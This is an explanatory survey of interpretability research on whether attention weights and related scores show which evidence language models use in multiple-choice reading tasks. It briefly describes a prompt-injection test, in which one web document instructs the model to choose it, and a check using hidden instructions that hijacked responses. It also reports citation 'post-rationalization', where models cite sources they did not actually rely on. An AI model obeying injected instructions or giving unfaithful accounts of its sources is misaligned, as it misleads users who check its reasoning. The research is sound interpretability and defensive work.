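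*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, reached a more favourable result for transformers. It used the 800 questions from PALRACE. In the main experiment, 25 people answered each question. They read the question first, then the passage, and then chose from four options. They earned less the longer they read, which gave them a reason to concentrate on what mattered.

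The networks were BERT and two of its relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, each with 12 layers of 12 heads. For every word in the passage, the researchers took the 144 attention weights used to update the marker from which the network scores the correct option. They fitted a linear regression that predicted people's reading time on each word from these weights and tested it on passages left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual reading times was as follows:

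| Source of the attention weights | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|
| Older recurrent network, trained on the task | about 0.1 |
| Transformers with random parameters | about 0.3 |
| Pre-trained transformers | about 0.5 |
| Pre-trained transformers, then trained on RACE | higher still for questions about details, no higher for questions about the whole passage |

The second row, a transformer with random parameters, is the most useful for judging the others. This model has learned nothing about language or exam questions, yet its attention still predicts reading time to some extent. One likely reason is that people look longer at long words, and transformers split long words into several tokens, whose weights the researchers added up. The 2021 version by Zou and colleagues didn't include this row, so the whole correlation of 0.5 could seem to come from training.

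Attention in the deep layers was sensitive to how relevant the PALRACE annotators judged a word to be to the question, but only in networks trained on RACE. Length can't explain this effect of training. People also spent more time on relevant words, mainly by going back to them. When they read a passage without knowing the question, relevance no longer predicted their reading time.

Zou and colleagues suggest why Sood and colleagues found so little agreement for XLNet. Sood and colleagues compared the last layer with native speakers, but that layer responds mainly to relevance, which has only a weak effect on native speakers' reading times. Sood and colleagues also tested whether networks are more often right when their attention resembles human gaze, whereas Zou and colleagues tested whether attention contains information about which words people look at. Attention can contain this information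 even if resembling people doesn't make a network more accurate.

Neither study is evidence that a network used the words with high weights. The larger study used regression to find the combination of the 144 heads that best matched the human data, and the network doesn't combine them that way. A plain average of the heads in the trained networks had a correlation of only 0.3 with the human data. Zou and colleagues note that human-like attention may not be the only good solution to the task.

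Later work also gives little reason to expect better networks to read more like people. *Eyettention II* used features from language models to predict eye movements and found that the smallest transformers, with about 110 million parameters, did better than larger ones. But human gaze can be useful in training. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, improved a network's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by having it imitate readers' gaze.

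### Attention that people approve of

The clearest separation of plausibility from faithfulness comes from sentiment analysis. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained recurrent networks to judge how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the feeling is positive and the word that shows it is "respect". Annotators had marked such words, and Zhong and colleagues trained the attention weights to match the marks. They did this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

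$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, D(A \,\|\, \hat{A})$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the network's attention, $A$ spreads its weight evenly over the marked words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On MPQA, a collection of news texts, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%. Online workers then judged the attention on examples that both networks had classified correctly, and found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9%. In direct comparisons, they preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

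To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking reduced the network's confidence most. They then went through the words from highest to lowest attention weight until they reached it. With the trained attention, this took 17 words on average, and the words ranked above the most influential one had 0.688 of the total attention. Zhong and colleagues describe this share as worse than a random baseline, which they put at 0.5.

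That baseline is right for nearly even weights but too strict for concentrated ones. If a network puts all its attention on one word out of ten, a randomly chosen word has, on average, 0.9 of the attention weight ranked above it. The trained attention may therefore have been somewhat better than chance by this measure. Even so, someone using it to find the most influential word would have to look through 17 words, so it is a poor guide to what the network depended on.

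The same training worked much better on GFBF, a collection of sentences about whether one thing helps or harms another. When the network was right, the search for the most influential word took 8.5 words with ordinary attention and 2.0 with trained attention. Training on only 100 marked examples reduced this to 2.1. Zhong and colleagues suspect the marks explain the difference, since they average fewer than two words in GFBF but more than four in MPQA, and often include words the network doesn't need. Training attention on human marks can therefore improve both properties, but we can't judge from people's approval when it has done so.

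### A right answer with well-placed weights

A correct answer and sensible weights together are weaker evidence than they may seem that the network used the right sentence, because the two can have a common cause. The marked sentence often shares words or topics with the question and the right option, and this overlap can attract attention to the sentence whether or not later layers use it.

A correct answer and a peak on the marked sentence may together be only weak evidence that the network used that sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network uses the marked sentence in 60 of the 100 questions it answers correctly, and that its weights peak there in 80% of those 60 questions and 70% of the other 40. The weights then peak on the marked sentence in 48 + 28 = 76 questions, and the network used the sentence in 48 of them, or 63%. Seeing the peak raises the probability that the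 network used the sentence only from 60% to 63%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the weights peak there when the network uses the sentence than when it doesn't, and we need deletion tests to find that out.

Language models that cite sources have a similar problem. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model actually relied on. They use "post-rationalization" for citing a document that merely fits the answer the model already had, and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful for questions based on Wikipedia. The size of the problem evidently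 depends on the model and the test. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it started from.

### What agreement is good for

A person who wants to check an answer may not need a faithful explanation. If a sentence in the passage proves that option C is right, it does so whether or not the network used it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested this kind of help on people looking for errors in AI-generated answers. Some passages came from BM25, a search method that ranks text by matching words and has no access to how the model reached its answer. With these passages, people worked faster than with the full document and did about as well. Explanations written by a language model also made people faster, but people relied on these explanations too much and became less accurate.

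Plausible highlights carry a similar risk. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marked the facts in the question that its reasoning referred to. People needed nearly 25% less time to check its answers, but the highlights could lead them to trust wrong ones. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) attributes 60% to 65% of users' errors to responses that didn't answer the question but seemed plausible together with their explanation. Showing people the source itself therefore helps. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who had both an explanation and the underlying documents could notice when the two didn't match, and some said this helped them spot the system's errors.

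Someone checking the model rather than its answer needs a faithful explanation. Sun warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns or unsupported evidence. A plausible explanation is at most a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes this position on explanations written by language models, arguing that they are useful for suggesting possible reasons for a decision but not for identifying its source.

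Human marks can reduce the number of deletions needed to test such hypotheses. Of the annotated RACE questions, 65.2% had at least two evidence sentences, and in 70.9% of those, at least two were adjacent. A passage of 18 sentences, about the average for RACE, has 153 pairs of sentences but only 17 adjacent pairs, so it makes sense to delete the marked sentences first and then adjacent pairs. If deleting the marked sentences has no effect but deleting an unmarked one changes the answer, the network may be using a shortcut, or the annotators may have missed another way to reach the answer.

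## How current language models choose among options

When a general-purpose language model reads all the options in one prompt and answers with a letter, its ordinary attention heads have to compare them. Unlike in BERT, each position can take in information only from earlier positions. In the tissue question, the vector at the end of option A therefore can't contain anything about the other options, and the vector at the letter C can't contain anything about the text of option C, which comes after the letter. Only positions after the last option can take in the full text of every option.

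Unlike the two-number form of the evidence filter, this design does not guarantee that the order of the options is irrelevant. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models change their answers when the options are shuffled.

Producing the right letter is also a separate skill from finding the right option. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested several sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, when they judged it by the letter, but 32% when they judged it by the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. It was also the only version that could reliably give the letter of an option identical to a word in the question.

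### Copying an internal state from one run into another

To find out which heads matter, researchers use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. Following the recipe that Wiegreffe and colleagues describe, an experiment on the tissue question would go like this:

1. Run the model on the question in its usual form, where the right answer is C, and record the score of each letter.
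2. Swap the texts of options A and C, so that the right answer is A. Run the model again and store the output of every attention head at the last position, where the model is about to produce the letter.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with its stored output from the second run. Let all later layers respond as usual.
4. Do the same for every other head, one at a time.

If the answer moves from C to A, the head's output carries information that helps decide the letter. With $s$ as the score of A, the size of the effect is

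$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{first}}}{s_{\text{second}} - s_{\text{first}}}.$$

If A scores 1 in the first run, 9 in the second and 7 after patching, the effect is 0.75. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) call this measure "faithfulness" in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, where the word refers to how well a component restores the model's behaviour, not to an explanation.

Patching replaces a head's output with values copied from another run of the same model. It directly changes only that output, so any change in the answer must come from it. A heatmap can't show whether the head affects the answer, because later layers may not use the head's output. The copied values are less artificial than zeros or equal weights because the model produced them in a real run, though the mixture of the two runs may never occur naturally.

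Changing a head may have little effect even if the head is important, because later heads can compensate. It helps to separate a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the final scores, from its total effect, which also includes how later components respond.

Patching's main limitation for claims about evidence is that it can find only components that carry whatever differs between the two runs. The experiment above uses the same passage in both runs, so it can find heads that carry the choice of option but can't show which sentence led to that choice.

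### Heads for letters and heads for content

Lieberum and colleagues applied patching to the largest Chinchilla model, which has 80 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads and a feed-forward block that processes every position separately, for a total of 5,200 components. On six MMLU subjects that the model was good at, 45 of these components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from the model's run on one question into its run on another, the model usually gave the correct letter for the first question.

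Some heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the last position to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's score. Other heads spread their attention over all four letters, or attend mostly to the same letter whichever option is right. On the tissue question, a heatmap of a head that always favours C would appear to show a choice, but the head would show the same peak on a question with a different answer.

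A correct letter head needs information about which option is right to attend to that option's letter. In a preliminary analysis, Lieberum and colleagues traced this information to "content gatherers", which attend from the last position to the final words of the right option's text. The most prominent one had a small direct effect on the answer but a large total effect. Patching its output changed where the correct letter heads attended.

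Some results didn't fit this account. Nearly all of the 45 components had a negative total effect on questions where the answer was B, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also tested the idea that correct letter heads look for "the nth item in a list". A simplified version of the heads' attention based on this idea worked as well as the original with the letters A to D, but with random capital letters it recovered only a third to half of the lost performance.

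The study deliberately left out how the model knows which option is right. Wiegreffe and colleagues also focused on the answer letter, but they compared two tasks that require very different kinds of knowledge. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. In the other, a trivial task, the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, patching layer 24 had the decisive effect on both tasks. On HellaSwag, a single head in that layer produced this effect. The same layer determines the letter whether the model has copied a colour or used common sense, so we can learn little from its role about how the model found the right option.

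### Deciding on an option, then finding its letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a delay when they labelled the options with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. They multiplied the model's intermediate vectors by its output matrix to see which letter was most probable at each layer. Before layer 29, Olmo gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and then it switched abruptly to the letters used there. This suggests that the model can choose an option before it selects that option's letter.

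Wong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. A probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but at the words that introduce the answer it could do so reliably only from later layers.

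They then shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, so the third option in the tissue question might now have the letter A. The probe at the end of the options still identified the third option, but not its new letter. In the late layers at the answer position, the probe identified the new letter but not the option. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first decide on an option and then bind it to its letter.

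A probe shows only that the information is present, so they also patched the relevant part of the vectors. The first experiment used a direction that separates right options from wrong ones at the line break after each option. Suppose the right text has the letter A in one run and B in another. Copying the values along this direction from the first run into the second marks A, now a wrong option, as right and removes that mark from B, the right option. In Llama, this moved A's score 75% of the way back to its level in the first run, compared with 38% in Qwen. When the letters had moved instead of the texts, the figures were 87% for Llama and 45% for Qwen.

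Copying the values to the options with the same text had almost no effect, or a negative one. That isn't surprising if the direction only marks an option as right, because the right text already had the mark in both runs. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that marks on individual options influence the answer.

The evidence for a single overall decision at the end of the options is weaker. Patching the part of the vector that identifies the winner had a negligible effect there and a strong effect only at the last token before the letter. The probe could decode the winner earlier, but the model's answer didn't depend much on that copy of the information, possibly because later heads read the marks at the four options directly.

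### A few heads that copy an option

The best evidence for such heads comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave four open models 489 factual questions with four options each. Before the options, the prompt contained either a neutral sentence or an appeal for a particular wrong answer, based on logic, credibility or emotion. The appeals made the models choose a wrong option in 34% to 63% of the cases where they had been right with the neutral sentence.

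For the patching tests, the researchers kept only cases where the model clearly switched to the intended wrong answer. They copied each component's output from the neutral run into the persuasive run and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. They identified one "decision head" in each of three models and two in Qwen3. They also repeated the test by patching only the heads' attention weights, leaving the value vectors unchanged.

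| Model | Decision head | Rise from copying its output (points) | Rise from copying only its attention weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |

In Llama, the next most influential head raised the probability by only 12.0 points. The attention weights account for 70% to 89% of each decision head's effect, so these weights matter, unlike many of those in the 2019 dispute over attention.

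Correct letter heads attend to the letters, whereas decision heads attend to the text of the options and the line breaks after them. Their outputs form four clusters, one for each option. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads copy the identity of whichever option they attend to, rather than computing the answer. A successful appeal moves their attention from the right option to the wrong one.

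The researchers then altered the heads in two ways. First, they identified a direction in the option vectors that largely determines which option a decision head attends to. They removed this direction from the head's key vectors, which it uses to compute attention scores, and then added a large amount of it at the end of one chosen option. Llama then selected that option in 56% of tests, Gemma in 76%, OLMo in 88% and Qwen in 90%. The figure would be 25% if the change had no effect, and random directions gave almost exactly that.

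Second, they trained a small correction to the decision heads' key vectors. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the decisions that had been right with a neutral sentence. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. Applying the same kind of correction to random heads in the same layers made almost no difference.

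The correction had more serious side effects on a second task, in which the options were four web documents and one contained an instruction telling the model to choose it. The correction reduced how often the models chose that document by 29 to 47 points. But when no document contained such an instruction, the models kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices.

The direction that Sun and colleagues found and the marks that Wong and colleagues patched both appear at the ends of the options, and both affect the model's answer. They may be the same feature, but the two studies used different models and neither tested whether they are. The models in both studies have at most 12 billion parameters, and much larger models may work differently.

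### The selected option and the evidence behind it

A decision head's attention can be a faithful explanation of which option the model selected. It doesn't follow that it explains which evidence the model used. Imagine two models that both choose C in the tissue question. One relies on the sentence about viruses. The other simply prefers options about preventing illness and makes no use of the passage. With invented numbers, the tests might give these results:

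| | Model that uses sentence 3 | Model that makes no use of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head's attention to option C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of C with the head's output from a run that ended in A | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probability of C without sentence 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The first three rows are identical. Patching confirms that the head matters in both models, but only deleting the sentence distinguishes them.

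Attention to option labels can even predict accuracy without reflecting evidence. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* measured how far the most-attended label was ahead of the second in a set of heads that copy labels. The questions were about images, and the experimenters changed only the style of the labels:

| Labels | Attention margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA | Attention margin, V*Bench | Accuracy, V*Bench |
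|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.609 | 87.5% | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.596 | 87.6% | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Greek letter names | – | – | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.526 | 85.7% | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.509 | 86.2% | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93 on both question sets, but it is calculated from only four or five label styles. With four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. The experimenters also didn't change the attention, so a larger margin may not be what raises accuracy.

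Even if the relationship is real, it doesn't reflect better evidence, because the images, questions and options were the same for every label style. The differences in margin must come from how the model handles the labels. A wide margin on the tissue question could likewise mean that the model copies the letter C easily, regardless of what led it to choose that option.

### How far the path from passage to option is known

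Sun and colleagues traced part of how a model gets from a text to the selected option. In one example, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan, but the appeal argues for Christopher Columbus by praising his skill as a navigator. The researchers replaced the name in the appeal with "a person" and left the options unchanged. They kept only replacements after which the model again chose the right answer. This let them patch between two runs that differed only in whether the appeal named the wrong answer.

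In each model, they selected eight attention heads in earlier layers that attended to the appeal and influenced the answer. They copied these heads' outputs at the option positions from the run with the name into the run without it. In Llama, this lowered the right answer's probability by 60 percentage points, which was 72% of the difference between the runs. In Gemma, it produced only 12% of the difference, although copying from the run without the name into the run with it produced 63%.

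A further experiment linked the earlier layers to the decision heads. When the researchers patched an earlier layer but held the decision heads' attention fixed, much of the change in the answer disappeared. When they copied only the resulting attention patterns into a fresh run, much of the change returned. In these cases, the name in the appeal affects the vectors at the options, which shifts the decision heads' attention and changes the answer.

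The heads do carry information from the text to an option, but the appeal names the option it supports, so the heads may only be matching a name with its copy. The tissue question requires more, because a model has to connect viruses with colds. The patches also replaced the heads' whole outputs, which included information from the options and instructions as well as from the appeal.

About 40% of the selected heads' attention from the words of the wrong option went to the appeal. Of that share, 29% went to the name, which made up only 5.5% of the appeal's tokens. Sun and colleagues call these figures descriptive because they didn't test each word's effect separately.

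Models that write out their reasoning before answering make the path longer. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The sequences differed from trial to trial, so the researchers could estimate how much each position influenced the answer. They coded the letter at position $i$ as $x_i = 1$ for one target, $-1$ for the other and 0 for anything else, and fitted the model's final preference $y$ between the two targets:

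$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. A perfect counter would have the same weight $w_i$ at every position. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far too much influence. The weights became nearly uniform and the answers improved when the models reasoned first.

Xue and colleagues measured attention in four of the models, using heads that responded to the letters. Attention from the position that produced the answer to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones, with or without reasoning. A heatmap from that position would have missed most of the evidence that the reasoning models used. In the examples they examined, the models went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, and the final position attended partly to those counts.

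The regression measures how evidence influences the answer, but the explanation based on written counts is still a hypothesis. The researchers chose the examples for illustration and didn't alter the counts to see whether the answers changed. Counting letters is also much simpler than reading a passage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a reasoning model's attention at the moment it answers shows how it used a passage, even when attention from many heads is combined in a learned way.

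None of these studies traced an inference from one sentence of an ordinary reading passage to an option, but their methods could be adapted to do so. For the tissue question, an experimenter could write a second version of sentence 3 that has the same number of tokens but makes "it keeps the classroom tidy" the right answer. Patching the vectors at sentence 3, then at the ends of the options, then at the last position would show where the relevant information is in each layer. Repeating the patch at sentence 3 with the decision heads' attention held fixed would show how much of the sentence's effect passes through those heads.

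## Getting evidence scores that predict the model's behaviour

Deletion tests show which sentences an answer depended on, but deleting every sentence for every question is slow, and raw attention weights are too unreliable to replace these tests. Three broad alternatives are fitting scores to the effects of deletions, building a model that answers from a few selected sentences, and asking the model what it relied on. All three can misidentify the evidence, so they need to be tested on whether they predict what happens to the answer when the text changes.

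### A separate fit for each answer

ContextCite estimates the influence of every sentence from a small number of random deletions. *ContextCite* gives the procedure:

1. Let the model answer with the full text.
2. Make about 32 shortened texts by keeping or dropping each sentence with a probability of one half. Describe each text by a list $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (dropped).
3. Run the model on each shortened text and record $f(v)$, the probability of the original answer.
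4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, and fit a linear model to them.

The fit chooses one score $w_j$ per sentence and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i) - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The last term is a penalty that sets most scores to zero, which is reasonable because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The penalty is also why so few deletions are needed. In one example, 32 were enough to score 98 sentences.

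For the tissue question, the fit might give $b = -1.0$ and scores of 0.3, 0.0 and 2.0 for the three sentences. The predicted log-odds of option C are then 1.3 with the full passage (a probability of 0.79) and −0.7 without the sentence about viruses (a probability of 0.33). Unlike an attention weight, that sentence's score of 2.0 is a prediction, which anyone can check by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the log-odds fall by that amount.

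With four options, the log-odds compare C with the other three together. To find what separates C from its nearest rival, B, we can fit $\ln(q_C/q_B)$ instead, using the same 32 runs.

On summaries and two kinds of question answering, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat all the alternatives tested, including averaged attention. Averaged attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, so a researcher who had tested it only on Llama might have trusted it too much. Hidden instructions that had taken over the model's response provided another useful check, because the experimenters knew the cause. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases.

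The linear model fails when two sentences contain the same information. In the earlier example, either sentence is enough for a probability of 0.70, and losing both lowers it to 0.40. The best linear fit (without the penalty) predicts 0.76 with both sentences, 0.63 with one and 0.48 with neither. It gives each sentence an effect, although deleting only one changes nothing. *ContextCite* suggests keeping a few deletions out of the fit and comparing the linear model's predictions for them with what the reading-comprehension model does, which would expose the problem in this example.

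A low score can also mean the model had already learned the content, as Trinh and colleagues found. The method requires about 32 extra runs for each answer, although these can all happen in parallel.

### Learning which attention heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid new deletions for each answer. Their method, AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), uses attention weights but learns from deletions how much each head should count. The score of sentence $i$ is

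$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(i),$$

where $a_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to all the tokens of the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the head's learned coefficient. Training goes as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each example, hide 32 random sets of tokens from all the attention heads and record the probability of the response each time.
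3. Predict the effect of each deletion by adding up the scores of whatever remains.
4. Adjust the coefficients to raise the correlation between these predictions and the log-odds of the response, averaged over the examples.

The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as averaging the heads. After training, they stay fixed, and scoring a new answer takes only the attention weights the model has already computed.

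Here is an invented model with two heads. The eye-colour question is a training example, and the tissue question is new. For simplicity, the last column gives the drop in the answer's log-odds from deleting one sentence at a time.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | 0.9 × head 1 + 0.1 × head 2 | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye colour: reflected light | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.095 | 0.2 |
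| Eye colour: inheritance | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.410 | 1.5 |
| Eye colour: frogs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.1 |
| Tissues: handle with care | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.3 |
| Tissues: desk and floor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.0 |
| Tissues: viruses | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.365 | 2.0 |

On the eye-colour question, the average has a correlation of 0.39 with the measured drops. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the correlation to 0.99, so training would move towards those values. If the same coefficients also suit the new tissue question, they give the sentence about viruses the highest score there, with a correlation of 0.99. The average gives the highest score to the advice to handle tissues with care, and its correlation is only 0.06.

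Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two models reading supplied texts and on a third that reasons in writing before it answers. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient-based method. It did about as well as a separate ContextCite-style fit with many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

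Training AT2 takes roughly 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring an answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 therefore takes less total time than making 32 deletions per answer once there are more than about 2,000 answers to score.

AT2 has two weaknesses that matter for multiple-choice questions. One is that it is trained using correlation, which ignores the overall size of the scores. Training rewards the right pattern within each example, but it doesn't teach AT2 to give low scores to an entire passage that the model hardly used. Some sentence in that passage will usually still get the highest score, so it's still worth running the question without the passage.

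AT2's scores also can't distinguish between answer options when the answer is a single letter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention contributes to all of the model's predictions, not just the word it produces. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, the model probably attends to text relevant to both. The model computes attention before it produces the answer letter, so AT2 would give each sentence the same score for option A as for option C. It can estimate whether a sentence mattered, but not which option the sentence favoured.

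### Why these coefficients have a better claim than α and β

Like the evidence filter's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the head coefficients are fixed numbers that can all be multiplied by the same positive factor without changing anything measured in training.

But AT2 multiplies them by attention weights, which do vary by question and by sentence. AT2 is also trained to predict the measured effects of deletions, whereas Yu and colleagues trained $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only to help produce correct answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2's scores on new examples by deleting text and checking the predictions. The scores would have failed this test if attention had contained no usable information about influence.

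This claim to faithfulness rests on the successful predictions, not on attention itself. A head can have a large coefficient without carrying the evidence to the answer, because it may attend to the same sentences as the heads that do. An experimenter would still have to patch a head to find out what it contributes.

### Scores that fit people better than the model

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, adapted AT2 to language models that choose among given options without writing any text. They deleted one sentence or table row at a time in about 45,000 training questions, recorded how the probability of the chosen option changed, and learned a coefficient for each attention head from these effects. Using attention from both the last position in the prompt and the positions just before it brought the largest improvement over AT2.

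The method added only 2% to 7% to the answering time of the models based on Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Single deletions took 33 to 36 times as long as answering with Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 deletions took 68 to 88 times as long.

Cheng and colleagues scored the methods against evidence that people had marked, on 3,279 questions from seven datasets. They say they are looking for text relevant to the question, not text that influenced the model. On this measure, Jevidence beat single deletions for 20 of 24 models, although it was trained only to imitate single deletions.

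That would be impossible if the measure were the effect of deleting one sentence, because the deletions measure that effect directly. Jevidence gained its advantage where deletion effects and human marks disagree, for example when the passage repeats the evidence or the model can answer without the passage. When the evidence is repeated, deleting one sentence may well fail to show that the model uses it, because the other copy remains. When the model doesn't need the passage, a high score for the marked sentence correctly identifies support for the answer but wrongly implies that the sentence influenced the model.

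When the model's answer was wrong, Jevidence also found the marked evidence more often than single deletions did. This could help someone correct the answer, but it is less helpful for finding what misled the model, since the model may have relied on a different sentence.

In another test, the question included a proposed figure that the model had to accept or reject. Changing the figure hardly affected how often Jevidence ranked a marked passage first, but it made single deletions much worse at this. Cheng and colleagues count Jevidence's stability as robustness. But a model may use different parts of a financial report to check different figures, and if it does, an explanation that stays the same is wrong about the model.

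### Answering from the selected sentences alone

Another approach is to restrict what the model can use. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, split the work between separately trained parts in a method called FRESH:

1. Train a network on the full texts and use it to give every word an importance score, for instance from attention or gradients.
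2. Select the highest-scoring words, or the stretch of text with the highest total score.
3. Train a second network that receives only the selected text and use its answer.

The importance scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful to the network that produced them. The second network never receives the rest of the text, so that text can't influence it directly.

One of their datasets was MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. With the best selection of 20% of the passage, the second network had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for a network with the full text. The question and the proposed answer stay in the input, so some of the 0.67 may not come from the passage. The loss was larger on some other tasks, such as single-sentence film reviews, where F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

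People found the MultiRC selections much less useful. When they judged 100 answers from the selected stretches alone, they got 69% right, compared with 65% for random stretches of the same length and 87% for text that annotators had marked. The four-point difference between selected and random stretches could easily be chance. The selections therefore accurately showed what the second network received as input, but they were not convincing evidence for a reader.

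Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why it selected particular text, or how the second network uses that text. This limitation is serious for reading comprehension, where choosing the right sentence may be most of the task.

The selection can even encode the answer. A selector could read the whole passage, work out the answer, and then send sentence 1 whenever the answer is C and sentence 2 whenever it is A. A second network could learn this code and answer correctly without understanding either sentence. Its answer would depend only on the selected text, as the method guarantees, but a person reading that text would learn nothing about the real reasons for the answer.

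Training the two parts together makes such a code more likely, because both then get rewarded for correct answers. FRESH trains them separately, which removes that incentive, but the selected sentences could still carry clues to the answer because its importance scores come from a network that has already learned to answer the questions. One test is to give the selected sentences to people or to other networks that had no chance to learn the code.

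### An advocate for each option

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, ran this kind of test on a related method. They assigned an "evidence agent" to every option, right or wrong. Each agent looks for the sentence that would most increase the probability of its own option, as judged by a trained question-answering network. For option $i$, it chooses

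$$\arg\max_{j}\; p(i \mid \text{sentence } j,\ \text{question},\ \text{options}).$$

To select more sentences, it repeats the search with the earlier choices included. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities when it receives just one sentence of the tissue passage:

| Sentence given to the judge | A (tidy classroom) | B (people hate it) | C (stops colds and flu) | D (hard work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
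| 1 (handle with care) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 (desk and floor) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 (viruses) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Each agent chooses the sentence with the highest value in its column, so the agent for A chooses sentence 2 and the other three choose sentence 3. This gives the reader the best available case for every option, which is closer to what designers wanted from cross-option weights than anything in the evidence filter. The reader can also see from the numbers how weak the case for B and D is.

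Perez and colleagues tested the agents on RACE and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. In one experiment, people answered 100 RACE questions after reading a single sentence. The table gives how often they picked the option that the sentence was meant to support:

| Sentence chosen by | When the option was right | When the option was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% |
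| People | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Search, with BERT-large as judge | 71.0% | 29.9% |
| Network trained to predict BERT-base's probabilities | 74.6% | 31.1% |

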